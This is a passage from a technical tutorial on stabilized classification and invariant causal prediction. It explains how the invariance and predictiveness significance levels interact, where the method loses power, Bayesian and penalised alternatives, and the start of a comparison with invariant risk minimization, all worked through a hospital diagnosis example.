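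| Feature | With invariance test | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| exposure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| blood test | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rapid test | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| locker number | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The difference correctly identifies the rapid test. But the locker number, which is useless, still gets a weight score of ½ because adding it to a good subset does no noticeable harm. The permutation score is a better guide here because shuffling the locker numbers barely changes the predictions.

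For the version without the invariance test, Pfister and colleagues score each subset by its error in the environment where it predicts best, so a feature that is informative in only one environment still counts. In the mouse study, the environments were a high-fat and a low-fat diet, and one target was Hmgcs1, a gene involved in making cholesterol. They repeated the analysis on many subsamples and plotted how often each gene had a positive stable score against how often it had a positive difference. The plot separates genes whose relationship with Hmgcs1 is the same on both diets from those whose relationship changes. Many of the genes that stood out were already known to belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one.

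### Default settings

In an appendix, Pfister and colleagues propose defaults for linear regression. They use the Chow test for up to three environments and a test on scaled residuals for more. They report that values of α_inv between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well, together with α_pred = 0.01. Their advice on the search depends on the goal:

- For a sparse predictive model, use l1 screening, keep as many features as computing time allows, and test all their subsets.
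- For exploring which features matter, use correlation screening and keep about half as many features as there are observations in the smallest environment. Then draw as many random subsets as is feasible, none of them too large for an accurate regression.

The R package for the 2021 method has different defaults. It sets both levels to 0.05, applies no screening and draws 100 random subsets (Pfister, 2022, *Stabilizing Regression and Variable Selection*). It can also test all subsets, which is better when there are few features. The package includes only linear regression, so using it for classification requires writing a new base model with its own test and score. Kühne and colleagues also set both levels to 0.05, without tuning, and used 250 bootstrap samples.

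### When no subset passes the invariance test

If only the empty set passes, the procedure ignores the features and predicts the overall rate of "yes" for everyone. If no subset passes, there is no best subset and the weights would be 1 divided by 0. ICP can end without finding any causes, but a classifier is expected to make a prediction. Neither the 2021 algorithm nor the 2026 one has a rule for this case, and the R package's manual doesn't mention it.

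If ICP's assumptions hold and the search includes the set of parents, the test rejects every subset searched with probability at most α_inv, because it would have to reject the parents too. Rejecting every subset is therefore evidence that something is wrong. One of ICP's assumptions may fail, screening may have removed an important cause, or a random search may have missed the invariant subsets. In a very large sample, even a small error in the test's models can also lead it to reject an invariant subset.

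If no subset passes the invariance test, the sensible default is to stop and look for the reason. Predicting the overall rate is not a safe fallback, because the empty set has failed the test too. If a prediction is unavoidable and the test's models are the likely problem, the subset with the highest p-value is a reasonable choice, which amounts to lowering α_inv until a subset passes. If deployment will closely resemble training, an ordinary classifier with all the features will probably predict better. In both cases, users should know that the invariance test does not support the classifier.

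## How do the two significance levels interact?

Stabilized classification has two settings, both between 0 and 1 and often 0.05. The invariance level, α_inv, is the p-value below which the procedure rejects a subset as not invariant. The predictiveness level, α_pred, determines how far a subset may score below the best accepted subset and still be included in the average. Only α_inv is an error rate. It also affects the predictiveness stage, because the procedure compares every subset with the best one that passed the invariance test.

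### What the invariance level controls

A valid test wrongly rejects an invariant subset with probability at most α_inv. Peters and colleagues design their ICP test to have this property for every invariant subset, not only for the true parents. Kook and colleagues prove a uniform large-sample guarantee for TRAM-GCM, meaning that beyond some sample size the error rate is close to α_inv for all distributions that meet its conditions. Under a weaker, pointwise guarantee, the necessary sample size could vary without limit across distributions, and the analyst wouldn't know how large a sample was needed.

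The error rate applies to each subset separately. If 64 subsets are invariant and the test rejects each with probability 0.05, it rejects about three of them on average.

Raising α_inv makes the test stricter, so it rejects more unstable subsets but also more invariant ones. Pfister and colleagues describe this level as controlling how stringently the method enforces stability. A lower level is less cautious here, unlike in other research, because it lets more unstable subsets through.

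### What the predictiveness level controls

α_pred is a quantile of one subset's bootstrap scores. It's easiest to see what it does with losses instead of scores, so that a subset stays if its loss is at or below the cut-off. If the best accepted subset has an average loss of L, its losses on individual cases have standard deviation σ, and there are n cases, then the cut-off is approximately

L + z × σ/√n.

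The multiplier z comes from the normal distribution. It is 2.33 for α_pred = 0.01, 1.64 for 0.05 and 1.28 for 0.10. Raising α_pred therefore tightens the cut-off and shrinks the ensemble towards the single best subset.

In the three-feature example, {1,2} has an average loss of 0.374 and a standard deviation of about 0.58. The table shows the cut-offs when {1,2} is the best accepted subset.

| Cases | α_pred = 0.01 | α_pred = 0.05 | α_pred = 0.10 |
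|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.509 | 0.479 |
| 1,000 | 0.417 | 0.404 | 0.397 |

The other invariant subset, {1}, has a loss of 0.500. With 1,000 cases it misses all three cut-offs, so only {1,2} stays. With 50 cases it joins the ensemble at 0.01 and 0.05 but drops out at 0.10. (These figures use the long-run losses. In a real sample of 50, the losses themselves would fluctuate considerably.)

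The procedure doesn't control the risk of wrongly dropping a subset that is as good as the best one, so α_pred = 0.05 doesn't mean that this risk is 5%. A test of whether {1} is worse than {1,2} would compare their losses patient by patient. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.48, so with 50 cases and an average difference of 0.126, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.03. That test would reject {1} at the 5% level, whereas the bootstrap cut-off keeps it. The cut-off reflects only how much the best subset's score varies, not how strongly the two subsets' losses are correlated.

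At a level of about 0.5, the cut-off is close to the best subset's score, so the method is nearly the same as using only the most predictive invariant subset. Above 0.5, even the best subset may miss the cut-off, leaving nothing to average. Very low levels can make the cut-off unstable. With 250 bootstrap samples, a level of 0.01 puts it near the second or third lowest score, which can change noticeably from one bootstrap run to the next. Using more bootstrap samples solves this, and takes little computation if the procedure only resamples existing losses.

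A low α_pred can keep weaker invariant subsets, which can provide some protection against changes absent from the training environments. For example, an equal average of the {1} and {1,2} classifiers has a loss of 0.407, slightly worse than the 0.374 of {1,2} alone. But if the laboratory's blood test later becomes a coin flip, the average has a loss of 0.537, compared with 0.654 for {1,2}.

This protection disappears as the sample grows, because the cut-off moves closer to the best loss. The subset {1} is kept only up to about 57 cases at α_pred = 0.05 and about 114 at 0.01. An analyst who wants to keep weaker subsets in a large sample would have to replace the bootstrap cut-off with a fixed allowance, such as 0.15 nats.

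### The best accepted subset sets the standard

The first stage can wrongly accept an unstable subset. The effect depends on how well that subset predicts in training. With 1,000 cases and α_pred = 0.05, there are three possibilities:

- If its loss is above 0.404, the second stage removes it. The empty set (0.693) and {2} (0.500) are harmless in this way.
- If its loss is between 0.374 and 0.404, it joins {1,2} in the average.
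- If its loss is below 0.374, it becomes the new best subset and the procedure computes the cut-off from its scores instead.

The last case is the dangerous one, and every subset that contains the rapid test falls into it. Wrongly accepting {1,2,3}, as happened in the earlier run with TRAM-GCM, moves the cut-off to about 0.220. This excludes both {1,2} and {1}, so a single false acceptance removes every stable subset.

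Lowering α_pred doesn't keep {1,2} in the ensemble here. The losses of {1,2,3} have a standard deviation of about 0.53, so {1,2} lies almost 11 standard errors from the new best loss, and no bootstrap of realistic size produces a score that extreme. Both subsets could be in the ensemble only if the sample had no more than about 23 cases at α_pred = 0.05, or 46 at 0.01. A lower α_pred helps only when the unstable subset's advantage is small. With 1,000 cases, a stable subset that was 0.03 nats worse than {1,2,3} would stay in the ensemble at α_pred = 0.01 but not at 0.05.

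The opposite error is less harmful. If the test wrongly rejects {1,2} but accepts {1}, the cut-off becomes 0.529 and the method uses {1} instead. The classifier is then weaker, with a loss of 0.500, but it still doesn't depend on the rapid test.

Both errors occur as α_inv moves past the illustrative p-values from the earlier run (0.008 for {1,2,3}, 0.35 for {1,2} and 0.62 for {1}). The next table shows this for the same 1,000 patients, with α_pred fixed at 0.05.

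| α_inv | Cut-off | Subset kept | Loss in training | Loss if the rapid test breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.008 | 0.220 | {1,2,3} | 0.192 | 0.658 |
| above 0.008, up to 0.35 | 0.404 | {1,2} | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| above 0.35, up to 0.62 | 0.529 | {1} | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| above 0.62 | none | none | | |

Raising α_inv makes the first stage stricter but the second more lenient, because the first stage then removes the strongest competitors. For example, the set {1} enters the ensemble only when α_inv is high enough to reject {1,2}. Raising α_inv can therefore shrink the ensemble, enlarge it or replace its members, whereas raising α_pred can only shrink it.

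The table also shows why the usual correction for multiple testing is a bad idea here. Dividing 0.05 by the number of subsets, eight, gives a level of 0.00625. At that level, {1,2,3} would pass and displace {1,2}. In ICP, the correction would at worst reduce the number of reported causes, but in stabilized classification it can lead to an unstable classifier.

### What happens with unlimited data?

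More data doesn't eliminate both kinds of error as long as α_inv stays fixed. Suppose the test has level α_inv and, as the sample grows, rejects every subset that isn't invariant with probability approaching 1. The number of features stays the same. Then:

1. The probability that any unstable subset passes approaches 0, since there are only finitely many.
2. The test still accepts the stable blanket with probability of only about 1 − α_inv, or slightly more if the test is conservative. A larger sample doesn't change this.
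3. If the stable blanket passes, the cut-off approaches its loss, so the second stage removes every invariant subset that predicts worse.
4. Invariant subsets that predict equally well normally stay. In a simple model such as logistic regression, a useless extra feature raises the loss by an amount roughly proportional to 1/n, while the distance to the cut-off shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n.

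The final classifier therefore predicts as well as the stable blanket with probability at least about 1 − α_inv. At α_inv = 0.05, up to one analysis in twenty still ends with a weaker result. In the three-feature example, this is usually {1}, or no set if the test also rejects {1}.

If several subsets are equally good, the method fails only when the test rejects all of them. With the useless locker number as feature 4, the test would have to reject both {1,2} and {1,2,4}. If the two decisions were independent, this would happen in 0.25% of analyses. But both tests use the same patients and nearly the same features, so the true figure is probably much closer to 5%.

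*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) contains a similar result for a method for finding direct and indirect causes. The method tests whether a subset is "minimally invariant", meaning that it is invariant and no smaller subset of it is. Even when the underlying invariance test has power approaching 1, the guaranteed power of the combined procedure is only 1 − α. For example, suppose {1} and {1,2} are both invariant. Then {1,2} is not minimal, but the procedure can only establish this by accepting {1}, which the test wrongly rejects with probability α.

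Lowering α_inv as the sample grows can make both errors vanish. If the test statistic is approximately normal, setting α_inv = 1/n gives a critical value of 3.3 with 1,000 cases and 4.9 with a million. Over the same range, the statistic for a fixed violation of invariance grows by a factor of about 32. The test therefore still detects the violation, and with a million cases it rejects the stable blanket in only one analysis in a million.

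This argument applies to a violation of fixed size. At any sample size, some violations are too small for the test to detect, and lowering α_inv makes more of them undetectable. The argument also assumes that the test can detect the violation in principle, which isn't true of TRAM-GCM when the residuals cancel.

### Low and high values combined

The table describes the four combinations, with 0.01 as an example of a low value and 0.20 as an example of a high one.

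| α_inv | α_pred | Typical ensemble | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | many subsets, possibly including unstable ones | a highly predictive unstable subset still displaces the stable ones |
| low | high | only the top scorers among many accepted subsets | one false acceptance determines the whole classifier |
| high | low | mostly stable subsets, including some weaker ones | the weaker subsets make the predictions less accurate |
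| high | high | one or two subsets out of the few that passed | the test may have rejected the best subset, or all of them |

A low α_inv with a high α_pred is the riskiest combination if features may change at deployment. It comes closest to ordinary feature selection, which picks the subset with the lowest training loss. A high α_inv with a low α_pred is the most cautious. In a large sample, α_pred matters less because any conventional value puts the cut-off close to the best loss.

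### Choosing the levels

In their simulations, Pfister and colleagues set both levels to 0.01, with five training environments of 100 or 250 observations each. They got similar results in the smaller simulation with a different invariance level. For the mouse data, they raised α_inv to 0.1 and left α_pred at 0.01. Kühne and colleagues used 0.05 without tuning it, on 30,000 training cases. With that many cases, if the losses had a standard deviation of 0.5, the cut-off would be only about 0.005 nats from the best loss. One of the 128 subsets passed both stages. These results don't show that 0.05 is a good choice for a few hundred patients.

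It makes sense to choose α_inv first, by weighing how much each of the two errors raises the loss. If the rapid test breaks, wrongly accepting {1,2,3} raises the loss by 0.284 compared with {1,2}, whereas wrongly rejecting {1,2} raises it by 0.126. Suppose that {1,2,3} is the only unstable subset in doubt, that the invariance test has 80% power against it at the 0.05 level, that {1} always passes, and that the errors are independent. For an approximately normal test statistic, the average increase in loss is as follows.

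| α_inv | Chance that {1,2,3} passes | Chance that the test rejects {1,2} | Average added loss if the rapid test breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 41% | 1% | 0.118 |
| 0.05 | 20% | 5% | 0.062 |
| 0.10 | 12% | 10% | 0.046 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 20% | 0.042 |
| 0.30 | 4% | 30% | 0.047 |

The best level here is close to 0.20, well above the conventional 0.05. With a larger sample the test would have more power, and the best level would be lower.

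The calculation also assumes that the rapid test will break. If the test keeps working as it did in training, accepting {1,2,3} lowers the loss by 0.182, so a low α_inv looks better. If these are the only two possibilities, excluding the rapid test reduces the average loss only when the chance of a breakdown exceeds 39%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome would exclude it even if a breakdown were much less likely.

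Ordinary cross-validation can't determine which α_inv to use, because it splits the pooled patients at random, so every part contains the same mix of hospitals as the training data. For the 1,000 patients above, it would lead to a level below 0.008, because the resulting classifier has a training loss of 0.192.

Holding out whole environments is better. The analyst runs the full procedure on all environments but one, measures the loss on the remaining one, and repeats this for each environment and each pair of levels. This requires at least three environments, because holding out hospital A or B when there are only two leaves the invariance test with nothing to compare. With three, each run uses only two environments, so the invariance test has less data and may miss a change that involves the third.

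Held-out environments also test a classifier only on changes of the sizes found in the data. If a third hospital's rapid test were right 90% of the time, the classifier with all three features would beat {1,2} there, and the comparison would favour a low α_inv. Pfister and colleagues used cross-validation over environments to tune a rival method, anchor regression, which limits how strongly prediction errors may depend on the environment. The shifts in their simulations were between −1 and 1 in training and between −10 and 10 in testing. When some informative features were unstable, the tuned method didn't generalize, which they attribute to the stronger shifts in the test environments. Choosing the levels by their worst held-out loss instead of the average puts more weight on large changes, but it still can't test for changes larger than any in the data.

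If an analyst picks the α_inv that gives the best results on the data being analyzed, the probability of wrongly rejecting an invariant subset may no longer match α_inv. An analyst who needs the two to match should fix α_inv in advance, or choose it using environments that the final analysis doesn't include.

It's also worth checking how sensitive the result is to both levels. The p-values don't depend on either level, so the analyst can store them and try a range of levels, fitting new classifiers only for subsets that newly pass. If the same subsets are kept for every α_inv between 0.01 and 0.2, the exact choice hardly matters. If lowering α_inv slightly admits a subset with a much lower loss, as happens at 0.008 in the example, the classifier depends on one borderline test result. Collecting more data from each environment or applying a second invariance test to that subset is then more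 useful than adjusting α_pred.

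## Where does the method lose power, and what goes wrong then?

When the training data contain too little evidence of instability, ICP reports fewer causes or none. Stabilized classification instead accepts unstable subsets and then favors them, because they often predict best in training.

With 100 patients from each hospital in the three-feature example, a test that compares the hospitals within every combination of feature values would reject {1,2,3} less than one time in five. Accepting {1,2,3} doesn't harm ICP, because the set contains the exposure and so can't remove it from the intersection of accepted sets, but in stabilized classification {1,2,3} replaces {1,2}.

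The underlying problem is that the procedure treats a failure to reject invariance as evidence for it. An equivalence test would instead keep a subset only if the data showed that the environments differ by less than some margin. That takes a lot of data. If the rapid test is right 90% of the time in both hospitals, it takes about 620 patients from each to show that the two accuracies are within five percentage points of each other (at the 5% level, with 80% power). With less data, a procedure based on equivalence tests would often keep nothing, which is how ICP fails. Kühne and colleagues leave a finite-sample analysis to future work, so they have no theorem on how often stabilized classification picks an unstable subset at a given sample size.

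### Why good predictors are hard to reject

The subsets that predict best tend to be the hardest to reject. The evidence against a subset is how much adding the environment to its classifier reduces cross-entropy, and this reduction can't exceed the classifier's own loss. When a subset leaves little uncertainty about the outcome, that loss is small, so any evidence of instability must be small too.

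In the example, adding the hospital as a predictor lowers the loss by 0.029 nats for the empty set but by only 0.008 for {1,2,3}. Rejecting the empty set with 80% power therefore takes about 65 patients from each hospital, while rejecting {1,2,3} takes nearly 500.

Differences between environments are even harder to detect when a feature is nearly perfect. If the rapid test were right 99.9% of the time at A and 99.5% at B, B's device would make five times as many errors, but even a direct comparison of the error rates would need about 2,900 patients from each hospital to detect the difference.

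### Weak shifts

The sample size needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size. To tell two accuracies p and q apart at the 0.05 level with 80% power, the number of cases needed in each environment is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

This gives about 140 for accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85, and about 3,500 for 0.91 and 0.89. The table also shows what it takes to reject {1,2,3} by comparing the hospitals within all eight combinations of feature values. These figures are approximate, especially in the first row.

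| Accuracy of the rapid test in A and B | Patients per hospital to detect the shift itself | Patients per hospital to reject {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.50 | 12 | 55 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 140 | 490 |
| 0.91 and 0.89 | 3,500 | 13,000 |

The invariance test needs more patients because it checks for a difference in eight places at once. The direct comparison needs fewer, but it requires knowing that the rapid test result is an effect of the disease, because a shift between hospitals is harmless for a cause such as exposure.

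A rapid test with accuracies of 0.91 and 0.89 can later fail just as badly as one with accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85, but the problem is much harder to detect in the training data.

Pfister and colleagues had this problem with their mouse data. Some genes predicted the target well and scored highly both as stable and as unstable, because the invariance test did not remove them consistently across subsamples. They conclude that the differences between the two diets were too weak to classify these genes either way.

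### Few environments, or the wrong ones

A feature's regression coefficient can be the same in two environments by coincidence. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) discuss a numerical model of this in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*. In the model, X1 causes Y, Y has variance 1, and X2 = s × Y + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. The strength s is 1/2 in one environment and 2 in the other, so X2 is a child of Y that has been intervened on. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X2 alone is s/(s² + 1), which is 0.4 in both environments. A test that compares only regression coefficients would therefore accept {2}, even though the effect of Y on X2 is four times as large in the second environment.

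In the pooled data, X2 predicts Y exactly as well as the true cause does, with a mean squared error of 0.5. If s later drops to zero, the error of the regression on X2 rises to 1.16, which is worse than using no features. A third environment with s = 1 would reveal the problem, because the coefficient there is 0.5. Comparing residual variances would also reveal it, because they are 0.8 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. Gu and colleagues consider such exact coincidences rare, but in a finite sample a near coincidence can cause the same problem.

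*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* includes a simulation with a similar pattern. With two environments, several sets of features remained plausible, but adding a third left only one.

More environments don't help if none of them changes the feature that will later change. If every hospital in the training data uses the same laboratory, a thousand hospitals provide no more evidence about a change in the laboratory's blood test than two do. More patients don't help either, because a subset of features that includes the blood test really is invariant across these hospitals.

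### Small or unbalanced environments

The precision of a comparison between two hospitals depends mostly on the one with fewer patients. With n_A and n_B patients, it is roughly proportional to n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B). A comparison with 900 patients from A and 100 from B is therefore about as precise as one with 180 from each. If B contributes only 50, the comparison can't be more precise than one with 100 from each, however many patients A contributes.

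When there are too few samples per condition, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* recommends merging similar environments. Its study of gene deletions, for example, treats all the deletion experiments as a single environment. But merging leaves fewer environments to compare, and it can hide a shift completely. Suppose three hospitals have rapid tests with accuracies of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.85. If the analyst merges equal numbers of otherwise similar patients from the first two, the merged environment has an accuracy of 0.85, the same as the third.

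### Rare outcomes

When an outcome is rare, a large dataset may still contain few informative cases. Suppose the rapid test detects 95% of sick patients at A and 85% at B, but performs equally well on healthy patients at both. Only the sick patients provide evidence of the shift, and detecting it takes about 140 of them from each hospital. If 2% of patients have the disease, the dataset needs about 7,000 patients from each hospital.

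Collecting extra cases helps, but only if the analyst uses the same sampling rates in every hospital. Keeping every sick patient and one in ten healthy ones multiplies the odds of disease by ten in both hospitals, so invariant subsets stay invariant. Collecting equal numbers of sick and healthy patients at each hospital multiplies the odds by different factors if the disease rates differ, and then even the true parents of Y fail the invariance test.

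### Many features

Adding useless features to an unstable subset can make the test less likely to reject it. With 500 patients from each hospital, the test rejects {1,2,3} about 80% of the time. If the analyst adds a yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to everything else, such as whether the patient's locker number is even, the test compares 16 combinations instead of eight, and its power falls to roughly 70%. With three such features, its power falls to about 35%. The larger subset still predicts almost as well as {1,2,3}, so if it passes the test, it replaces {1,2}.

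The number of unstable subsets also grows. With seven features, 64 of the 128 subsets contain the rapid test, and the procedure is safe only if the test rejects every one that predicts better than the stable subsets. If the test rejected each of the 64 with probability 99%, and the decisions were independent, at least one would pass 47% of the time. The decisions are strongly correlated, so the true figure is lower, but extra subsets still add a risk here that they don't add in ICP.

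Adding features also makes the hospitals easier to tell apart, which leaves fewer comparable patients. The test can check invariance only by comparing patients who have the same feature values but come from different hospitals. Suppose a subset contains ten independent features, each present in 30% of A's patients and 70% of B's, the same rates as exposure. The comparison then has only about a quarter of the information it would have if the features were equally common in both hospitals.

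### Classifiers that fit poorly

Most invariance tests rely on fitted models, so they can't detect a difference between environments that the models miss. Flexible models such as random forests can represent almost any difference, but need enough data to find it. In the three-feature example, the hospitals differ most for two combinations of feature values. One is an exposed patient with a positive blood test and a negative rapid test. Among 100 patients from each hospital, about two from A and nine from B have this combination. A decision tree that requires at least ten patients in each final group can't estimate separate probabilities for these two sets of patients.

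Poor fit can also cause the opposite error, for example when shrunken predictions lead a test to reject the true parents. Some tests miss certain differences between environments even with perfect models, because the average residuals cancel.

### When the assumptions fail

More data fixes low power, but if an assumption fails, more data only makes the test more likely to reject every subset.

This happens when an environment changes the mechanism of Y, as when hospital B diagnoses the disease at a lower threshold. Suppose this raises the probability of a diagnosis by five percentage points for exposed and unexposed patients alike. No subset of the features can account for this change. With a few hundred patients from each hospital, the test will usually still accept {1}, and the resulting classifier may be good enough for practical use. With about 1,400 patients from each, the test rejects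 {1} 80% of the time, and with far more data it rejects every subset.

A hidden common cause can have the same effect, even if the mechanism of Y never changes. Suppose exposure is the only feature, and half of the patients at each hospital work at a chemical plant, but neither hospital records where patients work. At A, 90% of plant workers and 10% of other patients are exposed. At B, 70% of both groups are exposed. The probability of disease is 10%, plus 30 percentage points for exposure and 40 for working at the plant, which has other hazards.

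An exposed patient then has a 76% chance of disease at A but only 60% at B, because exposure at A is a sign that the patient works at the plant. So {1} is not invariant. Neither is the empty set, because the overall disease rate is 45% at A and 51% at B. Kühne and colleagues explain this with the graph. Omitting exposure leaves the path E → exposure → Y open, and including it opens a path through the hidden cause, so no subset closes both paths.

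Low power can hide this problem. With 300 patients from each hospital, the test almost always rejects {1} but accepts the empty set about 70% of the time. Stabilized classification then predicts the overall disease rate for everyone, and nothing in the output indicates that an assumption has failed.

One sign of low power is that nearly all subsets pass. The environments are then probably too similar, or the samples too small.

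### Why unlimited training data is not enough

Even an error-free test would show only that the probability of Y given the features is the same in every training environment. Kühne and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that their method finds the stable blanket, even with infinite data, and describe its output as a proxy.

Pfister and colleagues give a sufficient condition. Besides faithfulness, it requires that whenever a subset fails to block the influence of some possible intervention on Y, the average of Y given that subset differs between at least two of the observed environments. So every kind of instability that could matter later must already appear in the training environments. We can't check this from the training data, because it depends on changes that may not have happened yet.

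The classifier also has to extrapolate when deployment brings feature values that never occurred in training. If all the training patients are between 20 and 60, the data don't show how age affects the disease at 80, even if age is a true cause with an unchanging mechanism. Kühne and colleagues don't settle which assumptions this extrapolation needs. People who react to a classifier may even seek out the regions where its predictions are wrong.

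### Choosing environments deliberately

The most direct remedy is to find or create environments in which the suspect features change a lot. Detecting a drop in accuracy from 0.91 to 0.89 takes 3,500 patients per environment, but detecting one from 0.95 to 0.50 takes about a dozen. A hospital that doubts its rapid test could run some stored samples on a badly calibrated device and treat the results as a separate environment. This approach is legitimate as long as it changes only how the feature arises, not how the disease does.

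Before collecting data, an analyst can list the features whose mechanisms might change at deployment and check whether each mechanism changes in at least one training environment. If one doesn't, the invariance test can't show whether that feature will stay stable at deployment, and the analyst has to decide whether to trust it. Excluding the blood test by hand, for example, would leave {1} as the best stable subset and raise the loss from 0.374 to 0.500.

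### A posterior over invariant sets

Instead of accepting or rejecting each subset, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* assigns each one a probability of being the invariant set. It fits two kinds of model for each subset S: a pooled model g of the outcome given the features in S, and a separate model p_e for each environment. The posterior probability is then

P(S | data) ∝ prior(S) × Π g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S),

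where the product runs over all cases, and each case uses the model for its own environment. If S is invariant, the pooled and separate models nearly agree and the product stays fairly close to 1. If not, the separate models fit better, and the product shrinks exponentially as data accumulate.

This gives borderline subsets much less influence. Suppose {1,2,3} just passes the invariance test with a p-value of 0.05. For a likelihood-ratio test with eight combinations of feature values, the product is then about 0.0004. For {1}, it is typically 0.37, more than 800 times as large. Stabilized classification would choose {1,2,3}, whereas the posterior would give it almost no weight.

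In theory, if there is exactly one invariant set, its posterior probability approaches 1 as the number of cases per environment, n, and the number of environments, m, both grow. The remaining probability shrinks at least as fast as

R × exp(−κ × n × m × μ_min),

up to a constant factor, where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. R depends on the prior and on the number of candidate sets. μ_min measures how much the environments differ: it is the average divergence between the separate models and the pooled one, for the non-invariant set where this is smallest. With two equally large environments, this divergence equals the reduction in loss from adding the environment. In the three-feature example, it is smallest for {1,2,3}, at 0.008 nats. A good but unstable predictor therefore slows down the Bayesian method too.

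Many environments don't make up for too few samples in each, because the models fitted separately to each environment are then biased. The theory still holds if this bias is smaller than the differences between environments, which requires a moderately large n.

The posterior has other limits as a replacement for the invariance test:

- It doesn't reward good predictions. In the example, {1} and {1,2} are both invariant, so the posterior spreads over both. It typically favours {1} by almost three to one, because the separate models have more parameters to overfit when the set is larger. An analyst who wants a good classifier would still need a second step that compares predictions.
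- It always produces an answer. If no set is invariant, the posterior concentrates on the set that comes closest. The probabilities still add up to 1, so they don't give the warning that an analyst gets when every subset fails a test.
- Exact computation still requires going through every subset. A faster approximation gives each feature its own inclusion probability and treats the features as independent. It handled 6,169 genes without screening, but it can't represent a conclusion such as "one of these two features, but not both".

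The experiments support the theory for numerical outcomes. In simulations with three features, the probability of the true set rose with the sample size, the number of environments and the number of features that the interventions changed. But all the experiments used linear models with normally distributed noise, so they don't show how well the method works for yes-or-no outcomes.

### How hard is the search?

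Every method so far either searches all subsets or takes a shortcut that might miss the right one. Gu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find the right subset in the worst case unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has disproved it.

Gu and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of features has the same regression coefficients in both, with at least one coefficient nonzero. This holds even without sampling error, when the exact covariances among the features and between the features and Y are given. NP-hard means that an algorithm whose running time grew only polynomially with the number of features could be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time.

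In the proof, Gu and colleagues translate a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant subset. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements about yes-or-no variables to be true. Three statements can be true or false in eight ways, and seven of these satisfy the condition. Gu and colleagues create seven features for each condition, one for each way of satisfying it, and add one extra feature to the whole set, so k conditions become 7k + 1 features. They choose the covariances so that a subset is invariant exactly when it contains the extra feature and one feature for each condition, and the chosen ways of satisfying the conditions don't contradict each other. Finding an invariant subset is then equivalent to solving the puzzle.

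They also prove several stronger versions:

- The problem remains hard when there is at most one such subset, so the difficulty doesn't come from having too many answers. (This version also allows randomised algorithms.)
- Approximate answers are hard too. With d features, no efficient algorithm can always get within a relative squared error of 1/(20d) of an invariant solution, if one exists. A refined construction raises this limit to d^−ε for any fixed ε > 0.
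- Examining all subsets below a certain size may reveal nothing about larger ones. A search that limits the size of its subsets can therefore miss the only invariant one.

These results show that no general shortcut exists for the linear version of the problem, and that collecting more data wouldn't create one. They are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical datasets are hard, and they have no practical consequences when there are only a handful of features. They also concern linear models with numerical outcomes, so they don't apply directly to stabilized classification.

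### Penalising unstable features instead of excluding them

Gu and colleagues respond with a method that replaces the yes-or-no decision about each subset with a gradual penalty. It chooses regression coefficients β to minimise

average squared error + γ Σ_j w_j |β_j|,

where w_j measures how much the predictions based on feature j vary between environments. With γ = 0, this is ordinary regression on the pooled data. As γ increases, the coefficients of unstable features shrink towards zero. In the simplest version, w_j comes from regressions on feature j alone, so the method needs no search over subsets. If the causes of Y are uncorrelated with one another in every environment, and the environments differ enough, a large enough γ recovers the invariant solution exactly. More general versions compute w_j from larger subsets, which takes longer but requires weaker assumptions.

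This method can't suddenly switch from a stable classifier to an unstable one after a small change in the data, as stabilized classification can when a p-value is borderline. With its penalty, the method minimises the worst-case error, measured relative to predicting zero, over settings in which the covariance between feature j and Y moves by up to γ × w_j. An analyst who expects larger shifts at deployment than in training can raise γ.

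Raising γ helps with weak shifts, but not with shifts that are absent from the training data, because the penalty is then zero for every γ. In the earlier model where s changes from 1/2 to 2, X2 has a coefficient of 0.4 in both environments when it is the only predictor. The simplest version of the method therefore gives X2 no penalty and reduces to ordinary pooled regression for every γ.

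## Why choose a subset of features instead of learning an invariant function?

Stabilized classification selects subsets of features and limits a classifier to the features in each subset. Other methods give the classifier every feature and restrict how it combines them. This second approach is more general because the classifier can still ignore some features. It can use stable information that no subset isolates, but it can also use patterns that hold across the training environments and fail later.

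### Invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier into a representation Φ, which summarizes the features, and a function w, which turns the summary into a prediction. Φ is invariant if the same w is best in every training environment. Among the pairs that meet this condition, invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the one with the lowest total training loss. Choosing a subset of features is the special case where Φ keeps some features and drops the rest.

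The best possible w depends on the loss. With squared error or cross-entropy, it returns the average of Y given the summary, so this average has to be the same in every environment. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the condition that defines an invariant set, applied to the summary instead of a subset of features.

With 0-1 loss, which counts wrong answers, the criterion is weaker. Kühne and colleagues show this with a cause X1, an effect X2 and an environment number e:

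- X1 is 1 with probability e/10.
- Y is 1 with probability 0.75 if X1 = 1, and 0.25 if X1 = 0.
- X2 differs from Y with probability e/10.

The training environments are e = 1, 2 and 3, and the deployment environment is e = 8. One possible classifier outputs X2 as its prediction.

| | e = 1 | e = 2 | e = 3 | e = 8 (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y=1) given X2 = 1 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
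| P(Y=1) given X2 = 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy of answering X2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Accuracy using {1} | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

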